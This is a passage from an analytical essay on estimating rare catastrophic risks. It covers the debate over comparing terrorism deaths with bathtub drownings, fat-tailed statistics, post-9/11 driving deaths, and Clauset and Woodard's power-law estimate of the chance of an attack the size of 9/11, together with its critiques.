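The method also assumes that the process stays the same over time. For wars, Cirillo and Taleb tested this by counting how often a new war was deadlier than all earlier ones. If 565 wars were independent draws from one unchanging process, the expected number of such records would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/565, or about seven. The wars fit this pattern reasonably well, and the large ones of recent centuries seem to occur at random times with no trend. Because large wars are rare, a test like this would probably miss a change that began only a few decades ago.

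The assumption that all events come from the same process is harder to defend for epidemics. The data include both the Plague of Athens and outbreaks since the discovery of antibiotics and vaccines, which should have made some diseases much less deadly. But Taleb and colleagues argue that global travel now lets a disease spread much further, so the intervals between past pandemics understate the present risk. A curve fitted to 2,500 years of epidemics cannot show which of these changes matters more, because it assumes the process never changed.

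## Terrorism set beside household accidents

Averages of past deaths mostly enter public debate through the comparison that terrorism kills fewer Americans a year than bathtubs do. According to a magazine profile that Econlib cites, Barack Obama often reminded his staff that terrorism takes far fewer American lives than handguns, car accidents and falls in bathtubs. The *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof has made the same point about ladders, stairs and lightning. Critics call this reasoning the bathtub fallacy.

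Mueller and Stewart give the fullest defence of the comparison in *Terrorism and Bathtubs*. These are some of their figures for the United States:

| Hazard | Period | Deaths a year | Yearly risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 2014 | 33,736 | 1 in 9,500 |
| Terrorism | 2001 | 2,982 | 1 in 101,000 |
| Drowning in a bathtub | 2011 | 431 | 1 in 725,000 |
| Tornadoes | 2008–2017 | 100 | 1 in 3.1 million |
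| Terrorism | 1970–2016 | 74 | 1 in 4 million |
| Lightning | 2006–2015 | 31 | 1 in 9.8 million |
| Terrorism | 2002–2016 | 8 | 1 in 39 million |

In the last row, bathtubs look more than fifty times as deadly as terrorism, but that row leaves out the attacks of 11 September 2001. The average for 1970–2016 includes them and gives a stronger comparison. By that average, terrorism killed 74 Americans a year, about a sixth as many as drown in bathtubs. Mueller also used a long period that included the attacks when he wrote in 2004 that international terrorism had killed about as many Americans since the late 1960s as lightning, accidents caused by deer, or allergic reactions to peanuts.

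Mueller and Stewart also observe that people tend to do little about a hazard once its yearly risk of death falls to about one in a million, or 300 or 400 deaths a year in the United States. Terrorism is well below that level even when 9/11 is counted, yet the country spends about $115 billion a year on domestic measures against it.

### Which years to count

Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, objects that comparisons between terrorism and household accidents often start counting the day after the last major attack. He draws a parallel with the Haitian earthquake of 12 January 2010, which by his figure killed about 100,000 people. A count that starts on 13 January shows earthquakes killing fewer Haitians than furniture does, while a five-year count that starts on 11 January gives 20,000 earthquake deaths a year. Alexander thinks neither number is entirely fair and sees no obviously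 fair way to choose.

An average can also jump without anyone picking a convenient date. Alexander supposes that flu kills 20,000 people worldwide in an ordinary year and killed 100 million in 1918. A hundred-year average would then be about a million deaths a year until 1918 dropped out of the period, and 20,000 afterwards. His figure for an ordinary year is far too low, since the usual estimates are several hundred thousand. With 400,000, the average would still fall from 1.4 million to 400,000. A reader of the blog proposed giving each earlier year a little less weight than the next, so that a disaster's effect on the average would shrink gradually, but somebody would still have to choose how fast.

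The year 2001 accounts for 86 percent of the American terrorism deaths that Mueller and Stewart count between 1970 and 2016. The other 46 years average about ten deaths each. The long-run annual average is therefore close to the death toll of September 11 divided by the number of years counted. Someone who began counting in January 2001 would have found terrorism deadlier than bathtubs until about the end of 2007.

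By 2016, however, bathtub drownings outnumbered terrorism deaths whichever starting year was used for the average. The average for terrorism is highest when counted from 2001, at about 194 deaths a year, less than half the number of bathtub drownings. Alexander accepts that people probably overestimate the risk of terrorism even with 9/11 included. He worries more about events that have not happened yet. By his rough figures, a giant asteroid hits the Earth once in ten million years and would kill about a billion people, so asteroids kill 100 people a year on average, although no one has ever died that way.

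### Thin tails against fat ones

Taleb objects to the kind of quantity being averaged. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, he gives a rule against comparing a multiplicative, fat-tailed process with a thin-tailed one. His example is the claim that it was foolish to worry about Ebola, which had killed two Americans, when diabetes killed so many more. He argues that if a newspaper reported the sudden deaths of two billion people, Ebola would be a far likelier cause than smoking, diabetes or getting tangled in bedsheets. Cirillo and Taleb likewise rule out comparing deaths from infectious diseases with deaths from car accidents, heart attacks or falls from ladders.

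The columnist Justin Fox applied this argument to terrorism in Bloomberg View. Household accidents are many small, unrelated events, so their total is stable from year to year, while a terrorist attack occasionally kills thousands. Baruch Fischhoff, the psychologist who ran the hindsight experiments, told Fox that "people who just look at the average are doing the analysis wrong".

Ebola is the obvious answer to Taleb's question about the two billion deaths, but this shows only which cause is likely once the catastrophe has happened, not how likely the catastrophe is. If the chance that Ebola kills two billion people in a given year were one in a billion, Ebola would still be the best answer, but this catastrophe would add only two deaths to Ebola's true mean annual death toll.

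The rule against comparing thin-tailed and fat-tailed hazards makes more sense if it applies only to sample means. The true means of two hazards are comparable, but for a fat-tailed hazard the average of past deaths settles too slowly to reveal the true mean. Taken literally, the rule would also forbid Taleb's own conclusion that people worry too much about diabetes and too little about Ebola, which compares a thin-tailed cause of death with a fat-tailed one.

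Mueller and Stewart reply that deaths from other hazards also vary widely. Tornado deaths can differ twenty-fold from year to year, and analysts still study them sensibly. Mueller and Stewart are right that variation alone does not prevent analysis, but tornadoes are a poor comparison for terrorism. By their own figures, terrorism killed more than 350 times as many Americans in 2001 as in an average year afterwards. Tornadoes also have physical limits, because each one damages a narrow strip of land and dies out within hours, while terrorists who want to kill more people can look for a deadlier weapon.

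### A break-even sum

One can work out how likely a much larger attack would have to be for terrorism to match bathtubs. The gap between them is 431 − 74 = 357 deaths a year. Alexander has a friend who fears that terrorists will steal a nuclear weapon and kill three million people. If such an attack has a chance *p* of happening in any year, it adds 3,000,000 × *p* deaths a year to the mean. Terrorism therefore catches up with bathtubs when

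p = 357 / 3,000,000, or about 1 in 8,400

The required chance is 1 in 840 a year for an attack that kills 300,000 people and 1 in 84 for one that kills 30,000. One nuclear attack per century, the rate Alexander uses to illustrate his friend's argument, would mean an average of 30,000 deaths a year, about seventy times the toll of bathtubs. Someone who put the chance at 1 in 100,000 a year would expect only 30 extra deaths a year and conclude that bathtubs are deadlier.

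The record cannot settle this disagreement. If the yearly chance were 1 in 8,400, the probability of seeing no such attack between 1970 and 2016 would be 99.4 percent, compared with 100 percent if the chance were zero. By the rule of thumb for quiet records, 47 years without an attack rule out only chances above about 6 percent a year, and a 6 percent chance would mean an average of almost 200,000 deaths a year. The death count is therefore consistent with terrorism being much less deadly than bathtubs or hundreds of times deadlier. Evidence about how attacks come about, such as Mueller and Stewart's account of the obstacles to building or stealing a bomb, can narrow this range.

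### Does one attack lead to others?

Taleb's argument about Ebola relies on contagion as well as on fat tails. Someone whose neighbour has Covid-19 is more likely to catch it, but someone whose neighbour drowns in a swimming pool is no more likely to drown, and may even take more care. Taleb complains that many epidemiologists compared the two risks early in the pandemic. The comparison may have been right for one person at the time, but it could not be used to estimate how many people would die.

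Terrorism is less clearly a multiplicative risk. Peter Franklin argues in UnHerd's *In praise of media scare stories* (2019) that it can be, because a campaign of terror and counter-terror can escalate, as in Northern Ireland, or turn into a civil war, as in Syria. Mueller and Stewart's own table gives this some support. Terrorism killed 38 people a year in Northern Ireland between 1970 and 2015, a yearly risk of 1 in 52,000, which is about fourteen times an American's risk of drowning in a bathtub.

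Mueller and Stewart call 9/11 an aberration because hardly any other terrorist act has done a tenth as much damage. In 2016 a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Terrorists used vehicles in about a dozen attacks over the next two years, but none killed more than 13.

One can model terrorism like an epidemic, by estimating how many further attacks each attack causes on average. If the average is one half, an attack leads to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, or one further attack in total, and the chain dies out. If the average is more than one, attacks multiply until something stops them. The American record looks like the first case, while Syria at the start of its war was probably the second.

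Mueller and Stewart consider only terrorism outside war zones, but most of the deaths that databases attribute to terrorism occur inside them. That limit is reasonable for judging what a few plotters can do in a peaceful country. But it excludes the places where the violence multiplied most, because a terrorist campaign that grows large enough turns its country into a war zone.

Governments can also multiply the deaths through their response. Franklin blames 9/11 for a series of American foreign policy disasters. Mueller and Stewart say that the fear it caused may have made the Iraq war politically possible, and that this war killed more people than the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They treat the war as a choice by American leaders and note that other presidents chose differently. After a suicide bombing killed 241 American marines in Lebanon in 1983, Ronald Reagan eventually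 withdrew the troops and still won re-election. Leaders who can choose a milder response should not treat war as an unavoidable result of terrorism, but forecasters have to allow for the chance that leaders will choose war.

Terrorism therefore probably does not multiply the way Ebola does, at least in a peaceful country. But it can have a fat tail, since a single nuclear attack could kill millions of people without inspiring another.

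### Do precautions keep the toll low?

Taleb also argues that deaths from terrorism are low "because of the attention it commands", and that they might rise steeply if people relaxed. Former vice president Dick Cheney claimed in 2009 that the security measures adopted after 9/11 had saved perhaps hundreds of thousands of lives. If anything like this is true, the yearly death toll counts only the deaths that prevention didn't stop, so a low toll cannot show that prevention is unnecessary.

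Mueller and Stewart examined 124 Islamist extremist plots to commit terrorism in the United States between 9/11 and the end of 2017. The plotters carried out 27 of them in some form and killed people in ten, an average of about six deaths a year. The authorities stopped the other 97. Mueller and Stewart judge most of those plotters naive and incompetent, and estimate that without the arrests the average might have risen to 12 or perhaps 18 deaths a year. They doubt that officials secretly stopped many more plots, partly because Marc Sageman, who followed the plots as a member of the intelligence community, says he saw no significant secret ones. They also doubt that security measures deterred many attackers, because attackers could have chosen a shopping mall or a train instead of an airport.

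This is good evidence about ordinary plots but weak evidence about rare catastrophic ones. If one plot in a thousand would have led to a catastrophe, a sample of 124 would have an 88 percent chance of containing none. Mueller and Stewart also note that Britain spends proportionally about half as much as the United States and has had about as many deaths a year. But Britain has about a fifth of the population, and in their own table a British resident's risk between 2002 and 2016 was more than three times an American's. Other differences between the countries may explain the gap, but the comparison is hardly evidence that the extra American spending achieved nothing.

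Mueller and Stewart also test counterterrorism by its cost, and say the spending would have to save 11,797 lives a year to justify itself. The calculation comes from Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, who used the estimate of spending from 2002 to 2017 in the Stimson Center's *First Full Accounting of US Counterterrorism Finds US has Spent $2.8 Trillion* (2018). He divided the total by $15 million, a high estimate of what Americans will pay to prevent one death, and got 188,740 lives over sixteen years. About 60 percent of the money went to emergency defence spending and overseas military operations, which had purposes besides saving lives in the United States. Homeland security spending alone would have to save 4,077 lives a year, still more than terrorists killed in 2001.

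The break-even approach also works for spending. Mueller and Stewart usually value a life at $7.5 million, so an attack that killed three million people would cost at least $22.5 trillion. Spending $115 billion a year would then pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of such an attack by about half a percentage point. That is more than forty times the yearly chance at which terrorism would kill as many people as bathtubs do. Someone could therefore consistently believe both that terrorism is ten times deadlier than bathtubs and that the United States spends too much on preventing it.

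This calculation covers the whole budget, but a cheap measure such as a locked cockpit door may be worth its cost even if the full budget is not. In 2017 the US Government Accountability Office criticised the Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport screening, for having no coherent way to compare the cost and effectiveness of its measures.

### Intent, public order and usefulness

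The journalist Jeffrey Goldberg wrote that bathtubs are not "engaged in a conspiracy with other bathtubs". Terrorists plan, learn from failure and want to kill more people than they have so far, which is a reason to expect past deaths to be a poor guide to future ones. Mueller and Stewart answer that terrorists in the West are mostly amateurs who still rely on guns and on bombs that often fail, and that they have innovated little since 9/11.

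Janan Ganesh of the *Financial Times* argued that deaths in bathrooms could multiply by fifty without threatening civil order, but that terrorism could not. On Mueller and Stewart's figures, fifty times as many bathtub drownings would be about 21,500 a year, more than the number of homicides. Fifty times as much terrorism as in 2002–2016 would mean about 400 deaths a year, or roughly one attack every six or seven weeks on the scale of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting, which killed 49. The increase in terrorism would plausibly change the country more, although it would kill far fewer people.

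Mueller and Stewart think that people exaggerate the social damage from terrorism. Before 9/11, 88 percent of Americans told pollsters they were satisfied with their safety from physical harm, and the number rose slightly afterwards. Cinema attendance and leisure travel both grew between 2000 and 2002. But these figures show the reaction to one enormous attack, whereas Ganesh describes a sustained campaign. Mueller and Stewart mention in a note that European studies, which focus on places such as Northern Ireland, found that terrorism reduced people's satisfaction with life.

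Mueller and Stewart also accept that counting deaths is only a first step, and they estimate the total cost of several attacks. For 9/11, they value the lives lost at $25 billion and put the whole cost, including lost business and tourism, at about $250 billion. They put a year of bathtub drownings at $3.7 billion, which includes $1 million per death for grief because about half of the victims are babies and infants. Spread over the 47 years from 1970 to 2016, 9/11 alone cost about $5.3 billion a year, more than bathtub drownings. With their lowest estimate of the indirect costs, it would be about $2.3 billion a year, less than the drownings. Mueller and Stewart suspect that their higher estimates are too high. Even so, counting more than deaths can reverse the ranking without any attack larger than those on record.

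Fox's remaining objection is that bathtubs are useful and terrorists are not. Americans accept some 40,000 road deaths a year because they value their cars. Mueller and Stewart reply that people also ignore small risks that bring no benefit, such as lightning. Usefulness explains why people don't want to ban bathtubs, but it doesn't change how many people each hazard is likely to kill.

### What fear costs

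Fear of terrorism can cause deaths. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, examined how Americans traveled after 9/11. In the last three months of 2001, they flew between 12 and 20 percent fewer miles than a year earlier. Driving had been growing by 0.9 percent a year before the attacks, but it grew by about 3 percent over the next twelve months before its growth slowed again. The growth was fastest on rural interstate highways, which people use for long trips.

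Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes in the twelve months after the September 11 attacks with the average for the same months in 1996–2000, adding nine crashes a month because the 2001 numbers were already slightly higher before the attacks. There were 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that made 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes. According to a comparison Gigerenzer cites, driving 12 miles is about as dangerous as taking a nonstop flight. Driving 3,000 miles across the country would therefore have been as safe as flying nonstop only if flying had become about 250 times as dangerous.

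Su and colleagues disputed the explanation, as Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019) recount in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*. Su's team found that the increase in driving was not unusual, because American mileage had been growing by an average of 2.9 percent a year since 1970. The team found extra deaths only in the north-east, and suggested that stress had made people there drive worse. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer then compared individual states. They found that driving per inhabitant had risen by 27 miles a month, compared with about 10 in earlier years, and that deaths had risen most where driving had risen most, regardless of distance from New York.

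*Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 altogether, after controlling for weather, road conditions and time trends. More than a thousand people therefore probably died this way. Fear may not have been the only reason people drove. Delays at airport security also encouraged them to drive short distances, according to Schneier on Security's *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (2013), which reports one study's estimate that this caused 500 or more extra deaths a year. If that is right, security delays have led to more deaths in a typical year than bathtubs have.

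Attacks elsewhere had different effects. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months but did not drive more, perhaps because fewer of them owned cars or because they were used to terrorism. Ayton and colleagues found that after the London bombings of 2005, people made 7 percent fewer underground journeys than expected and 11 percent more bicycle journeys. There were 214 more cycling casualties than expected in the second half of the year, but no increase in car casualties.

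Adding the largest estimate of road deaths to the American toll raises terrorism's average for 1970–2016 from 74 deaths a year to about 123, still far below the number of bathtub deaths. Defenders of the comparison can also cite the road deaths as evidence that people would be safer if they were less afraid.

But the comparison may not make people less afraid. Mueller and Stewart cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls the problem probability neglect. When a danger arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad the outcome would be and pay little attention to how unlikely it is. Sunstein therefore thinks comparing terrorism with bathtub accidents is unlikely to calm anyone, and that talking about something else and letting time pass may work better. Mueller and Stewart still think officials should try, since some voters might respond to an adult conversation.

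Taleb, by contrast, credits the public with "a good tail risk detector". Fearing a disaster that kills many people at once makes some sense. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* compares an event that kills 100 people with a hazard that kills ten a year for ten years, and questions whether it is a bias to fear the first more. Victims of the slower hazard live, on average, four and a half years longer than if they had all died at the start. But this difference is modest, and the record of public fear does not fit Taleb's claim well. Before the September 11 attacks, there was little public demand for stronger cockpit doors, although suicide hijacking was already a real danger. Afterwards, many Americans avoided planes. Their fear seems to have followed the disaster, too late for a good detector of tail risks.

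### Deaths and the news

Taleb's most public quarrel about such comparisons concerned a chart of what Americans die from, what they search for on Google and what newspapers report. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, a research publication based at Oxford, made the chart from data that came from Owen Shen, a student in San Diego. Nieman Lab (2019) reports that heart disease received about a tenth of the news coverage that its share of deaths would suggest, while homicide received 31 times its share and terrorism 3,900 times. Bill Gates shared the chart and wrote that people must fight the fear instinct that distorts their view of the world.

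Taleb called this naive empiricism. Gates also believes that climate change threatens humanity's existence, and a threat of that kind cannot appear in counts of past deaths. Taleb adds that heart disease, cancer and Alzheimer's mostly affect the old, so younger people should be more concerned about terrorism and epidemics. This is only partly convincing, since habits formed in youth, such as smoking, affect the later risk of cancer and heart disease.

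The latest version of the chart, in Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), compares American deaths in 2023 with mentions of their causes in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 percent of the deaths from the fifteen causes studied but received 7 percent of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people that year, it was more than 18,000 times.

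The last ratio is extremely sensitive to the year. It implies that terrorism received about 12 percent of the coverage. If the newspaper had given terrorism the same share in a year with as many terrorism deaths as 2001, the ratio would have been about 100. The chart's creators recognise that a newspaper that covered each cause of death in exact proportion would report on heart disease every day. They want readers to know that coverage does not match deaths, but do not think it should. This answers much of Taleb's criticism. But they also remark that most Americans still see international terrorism as a critical threat although its impact in the United States has been low for two decades, a period that begins just after 9/11.

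### Worry, spending and forecasting

The comparison is most useful as advice about how much to worry about one's own safety. An attack that killed three million Americans would kill about one in 110 of them. If the chance of such an attack were 1 in 8,400 per year, it would add about 1 in 920,000 to an average person's yearly risk of death. Even at one attack per century, the added risk would be about 1 in 11,000, slightly less than the risk of dying in traffic. People in the likeliest target cities would face more danger, but they could do little about it except move away.

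A government cannot simply scale up this personal risk. Taleb and colleagues point out that a risk can be tiny for each individual and extreme for the group. A person may have the same chance of dying in an isolated accident as in an attack that might destroy a city, but only the attack could also destroy the city's hospitals and government.

Comparing deaths from terrorism and bathtubs can also end the analysis of public spending too early. Anderson (2017), in *The Bathtub Fallacy and Risks of Terrorism*, asks what security measure could withstand scrutiny if everyone took a risk of 1 in 4 million as the central fact. Mueller and Stewart quote this remark and suspect that it explains why officials avoid such comparisons. Both sides still want a full accounting of costs and benefits. That requires knowing how much a particular measure reduces the risk, which officials can't work out from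 the two death tolls.

The comparison is weakest as a forecast. By Mueller and Stewart's figures, terrorism killed about 12 Americans a year between 1970 and 2000. An analyst relying on that average would have expected about 12 deaths in 2001, but terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people that year, as many as in 250 years at the earlier rate. If the analyst had then used 2001 to predict later years, the forecast would have been nearly 3,000 deaths a year, but the average over the next fifteen years was eight.

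## Estimating the chance of another attack as large as 9/11

Analysts can study the sizes of individual attacks instead of averaging deaths by year. If those sizes follow a regular curve, the many attacks that kill ten or fifty people give some information about the rare ones that kill thousands. Clauset and Woodard (2013) used this idea in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* to estimate how likely an attack as large as 9/11 had been, given the other attacks on record.

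### The method

They started with a database that lists 13,274 terrorist attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007 in which somebody died.

1. They removed the attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people by their count. The largest attack left was one in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, which killed about 500.
2. They made a new list of the same length by drawing attacks at random from the rest and putting each one back after drawing it. Some attacks therefore appeared several times and others not at all. Statisticians call this a bootstrap, and it imitates how different the record might have looked by chance.
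3. In each new list, they found the size above which a power law fitted best, often about 10 deaths, and estimated the exponent from the attacks above it.
4. They calculated the chance that at least one of those attacks would kill 2,749 people or more.
5. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

The arithmetic in step 4 is short. The database has 994 attacks with at least 10 deaths, and the best estimate of the exponent is 2.4. This is the exponent of the density, so the tail exponent is one lower, or 1.4. The chance that an attack with at least 10 deaths kills 2,749 or more is (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or about 1 in 2,600. With 994 such attacks, the chance of at least one is

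1 − (1 − 1/2,600)^994 ≈ 32 percent

Clauset and Woodard also fitted the lognormal and the stretched exponential, two curves whose tails eventually become thinner than any power law's. Statistical tests did not show which of the three curves was right.

| Curve fitted to the tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
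| Power law, threshold fixed at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6–17% |

They had suggested calling an event statistically unlikely if its chance was below about 1 percent. They concluded that the size of 9/11 was not an outlier, because all the estimates are well above that threshold. The estimates cover the whole world, so the chance for the United States alone would be lower.

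A tail exponent of 1.4 means a finite mean but an infinite variance. On the fitted curve, attacks with at least 10 deaths kill 35 people on average, and the chance of an attack of at least a given size falls by a factor of about 2.6 each time that size doubles. For wars, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* gives an exponent between 0.4 and 0.7, too low for a finite mean. Terrorism therefore belongs in Extremistan but is less extreme than war. A few decades of data still give a poor estimate of its long-run average.

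### Checks and forecasts

One check used only attacks before 1998, about 12 percent of the database, and estimated a 47.5 percent chance of an attack as large as 9/11. An analyst could in principle have made this calculation before 2001, but would have had no reason to choose 2,749 deaths as the threshold. The check does not show cleanly whether the risk changed over time, because the database covers mainly international attacks before 1998 and both domestic and international ones afterwards. International attacks have a fatter tail, with an exponent of about 0.9. This is too low for a finite mean, so an average would be meaningless, but the chance of an attack exceeding any given size is still well defined and can be estimated.

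Using the Global Terrorism Database instead raised the estimate to 53 percent, with an interval from 12 to 85 percent. That database defines terrorism more broadly and includes a 1994 massacre of 1,180 Tutsi refugees in Rwanda, which the other database omits.

The results for economically developed countries are more relevant to an American official, but they are much less stable. Clauset and Woodard got about 3 percent when they estimated the threshold from the data and 22.5 percent when they fixed it at 10 deaths. Only about one in twenty of the attacks happened in these countries.

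Clauset and Woodard then put 9/11 back into the data and forecast the chance of at least one attack of that size, anywhere in the world, between 2012 and 2021. The forecast depends heavily on how many deadly attacks there are, a number that had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. They therefore considered three scenarios:

| Curve | Optimistic: 400 deadly attacks a year | Status quo: 2,000 | Pessimistic: 10,000 |
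|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Lognormal | 4% | 19% | 64% |

No such attack took place in those ten years. In the status quo scenario, the chance of this outcome was 54 percent under the power law and 81 percent under the lognormal. The absence of an attack is therefore weak evidence for the lognormal, under which it was only 1.5 times as likely.

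### Which attacks belong in the tail

The editors of the *Annals of Applied Statistics* chose "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events" to engage the audience at a statistics conference in 2013, according to Paddock's *Editorial* (2013). The journal printed six discussions of the paper, by Mohler; Reich and Porter; White; Gill; Schoenberg; and Cui, Rohe and Zhang (all 2013).

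Reich and Porter refitted the data with the generalized Pareto distribution, the kind of curve that Cirillo and Taleb fitted to epidemics. It has one more adjustable parameter than a power law, and its tail can be fat, thin or even bounded. The result depended on how large an attack had to be to count as part of the tail:

| Threshold | Attacks above it | Estimated chance of an attack as large as 9/11 |
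|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 853 | 9% |
| 50 deaths | 102 | 1% |
| 100 deaths | 33 | About 0 |

Reich and Porter prefer the higher thresholds. They doubt that 853 attacks are comparable to 9/11, and they point out that meteorologists would hesitate to predict tropical storms from data on ordinary thunderstorms.

The simple power law predicts about 102 attacks with more than 50 deaths, the same number as in the record, and about 39 with more than 100, compared with 33 in the record. So the curve fits medium-sized attacks very well but may slightly overestimate the number of larger ones. But 33 attacks are too few to establish that the tail is thin. Reich and Porter's own interval for the shape of the curve ranges from a bounded tail to a power law with an exponent of 4. If the chance of 9/11 was close to zero on their curve, the attack must have come from a different process, as a dragon king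 would. The other attacks would then give no information about how often to expect another one that large.

Mohler also thinks the method gives too little weight to the largest events, because it chooses the threshold by how well the curve fits overall. When he fitted a separate power law to the 43 bombings that killed more than 80 people, the estimated chance of one as large as 9/11 fell from 37 percent to about 4 percent. He also calculated that under the original curve, with a density exponent of 2.4, the largest of the 994 attacks had a 5 percent chance of killing more than about 12,000 people and a 1 percent chance of killing more than 37,000. Mohler asks whether common types of attack, such as shootings, could ever kill so many. If they could not, the curve must bend downwards somewhere.

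Clauset and Woodard tested their method on artificial data from a power law, and its estimates were accurate. Cui and colleagues tested it on other artificial data. The method's 90 percent intervals should have contained the true chance 90 percent of the time, but in two of six tests they did so only 64 and 71 percent of the time. In the test with the 71 percent result, the true curve was a generalized Pareto distribution and the method also had to estimate the threshold. It tended to estimate a fatter tail than the real one. This suggests that the published intervals are too narrow if the true curve is not a power law.

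### Whether terrorism is one process

The method treats the death toll of each attack as an independent draw from a distribution that is the same everywhere and never changes. Gill replies that this is "clearly not the case empirically". Home-grown terrorism in Western Europe declined sharply after groups such as the Provisional IRA and Baader-Meinhof disappeared, and Eastern Europe had almost none before the Soviet Union collapsed.

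White illustrates the danger with assassinations of American presidents. Nobody had assassinated a president by 1864, so a forecast based only on the record would have been zero assassinations in the next forty years. Assassins then killed three of the ten presidents between 1865 and 1901. A forecast made in 1902 from the previous forty years would have been about five assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was one.

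The 1864 forecaster could have made a better estimate than zero. By Laplace's rule of succession, sixteen presidents without an assassination imply a risk of 1 in 18 for the next. That is still far below the rate of 3 in 10 that followed, because the danger had changed. Corrections like this allow for a small sample, but not for a change in the danger that nobody has noticed yet.

Changes in how often attacks happen are easier to allow for than changes in how large they are. Mohler, who modelled attacks as coming in waves, expected 1,000 to 3,000 attacks with at least 10 deaths between 2012 and 2021. Clauset and Woodard's status quo scenario implies about 1,650. Clauset and Woodard's scenarios make some allowance for a changing number of attacks but assume that the distribution of sizes stays the same.

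Definitions also complicate the estimate. Gill argues that the main database includes acts better described as war crimes. Schoenberg, who compares terrorism to earthquakes, notes that it can be very hard to decide where one event ends and another begins. Gill also questions whether deaths are the right measure. In May 2013, two men killed an off-duty soldier in London, and the murder became known throughout the West. A series of attacks in Iraq that month killed 449 people but attracted little attention in the West. Since Taleb defines Black Swans partly by their impact, a curve of death tolls can miss some of them.

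In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard defend the power law mainly on the grounds that it was the only curve for which researchers had published an explanation of how large attacks arise. They also warn that flexible curves can fit chance features of a small sample, especially when a higher threshold leaves fewer attacks. They admit that statistics offers no clear way to choose between models that use different numbers of events. Their warning about small samples is a fair reason to distrust an estimate of zero from 33 attacks. Their main defence is weaker, because they also say that researchers still disagree about which explanation, if any, is correct.

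One later explanation supposes that armed groups repeatedly merge and sometimes break apart. *Simple fusion-fission quantifies Israel-Palestine violence and suggests multi-adversary solution* (2024) uses this idea to derive tail exponents between 1 and 1.5, which roughly match data from the Israel-Palestine conflict. It also reports that exponents for conflicts and terrorism around the world range from about 0.4 to 4.2, so the global figure of 1.4 may be an average over very different places.

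### Two forecasts by experts

Experts can consider dangers that do not appear in the historical record, such as nuclear terrorism. Mueller and Stewart list two prominent forecasts. In 2004 Graham Allison of Harvard judged that, "on the current path", a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin estimated a 20 percent chance per year of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city, whether terrorists or someone else caused it. At that rate, the chance of at least one such explosion in the eleven years to 2018 would be 91 percent.

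Neither explosion happened, and Mueller and Stewart call the warnings empty. The evidence against Garwin's estimate of 20 percent a year is fairly strong. At that rate, eleven years without such an explosion would have had a probability of about 9 percent, compared with 90 percent at a rate of 1 percent a year, so those years favour the lower estimate by about ten to one. By late 2026 there had been nineteen such years, which would happen only 1.4 percent of the time at Garwin's rate.

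Allison's forecast is harder to fault. If "more likely than not" meant 60 percent, a decade without an attack still had a 40 percent chance. He also allowed for governments changing course, so the forecast would not be wrong if better protection of nuclear material had prevented an attack.

These failures also don't show that the risk is negligible. Eleven quiet years are almost equally likely whether the yearly chance is 1 percent or 0.1 percent, but that tenfold difference matters a great deal when the death toll could be in the millions.

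These failed forecasts are some reason to discount the next alarming one, especially because forecasters have an incentive to sound alarmed. Michael Sheehan, once a senior counterterrorism official in New York City, said that it is "always safer to predict the worst", since people seldom hold exaggerators to account. The attack to which Clauset and Woodard gave a 46 percent chance did not happen either, but they published their data and assumptions, so critics could find out what the number depended on, which is much harder to do with a bare judgement.

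### Attacks and models since 2001

The Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 was the deadliest terrorist attack since 9/11, according to Vision of Humanity's *Deadliest terror groups in 2024*. It was one of four terrorist attacks since 1970 with more than 1,000 deaths. The 7 October Parliamentary Commission's *Executive Summary* puts the toll at 1,182, and other sources give about 1,200. The American think tank CSIS, in *Hamas's October 7 Attack*, ranks it as the third deadliest since 1970 and the deadliest relative to population, with slightly more than one death for every 10,000 Israelis.

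Such rankings depend on what people count as terrorism. CSIS leaves out attacks on military targets, attacks in a campaign for territory, ethnic cleansing such as the Rwandan genocide, and insurgent tactics in an active conflict. Looser rules would add large events to the tail, and stricter ones might remove some.

If there were 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the power law with an exponent of 1.4 would predict an attack with more than 1,000 deaths about once every four years, or nearly five between 2008 and 2025. At most three occurred, since one of the four on Vision of Humanity's list is 9/11. The shortfall could be chance, but a thinner tail or fewer than 2,000 attacks a year would also explain it.

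Terrorism has declined recently, and fewer attacks mean fewer chances of a very large one. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026*, deaths fell from a peak of 10,882 in 2015 to 5,582 in 2025, the lowest number since its data began in 2007. Only one attack in 2025 killed more than 100 people, with 120 deaths, compared with five such attacks in 2024.

Only 1 percent of terrorism deaths in 2025 occurred outside countries affected by conflict. The global curve therefore comes mostly from places very unlike the United States, and it is hard to replace with a local one. *Spatio-temporal extreme event modeling of terror insurgencies* (2021) estimated the risk of extreme attacks by place and time but had too little data for the United States and Britain. According to the same paper, many countries may also have under-reported the severity of attacks before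 2000, which would make the growth in large attacks look greater than it was.

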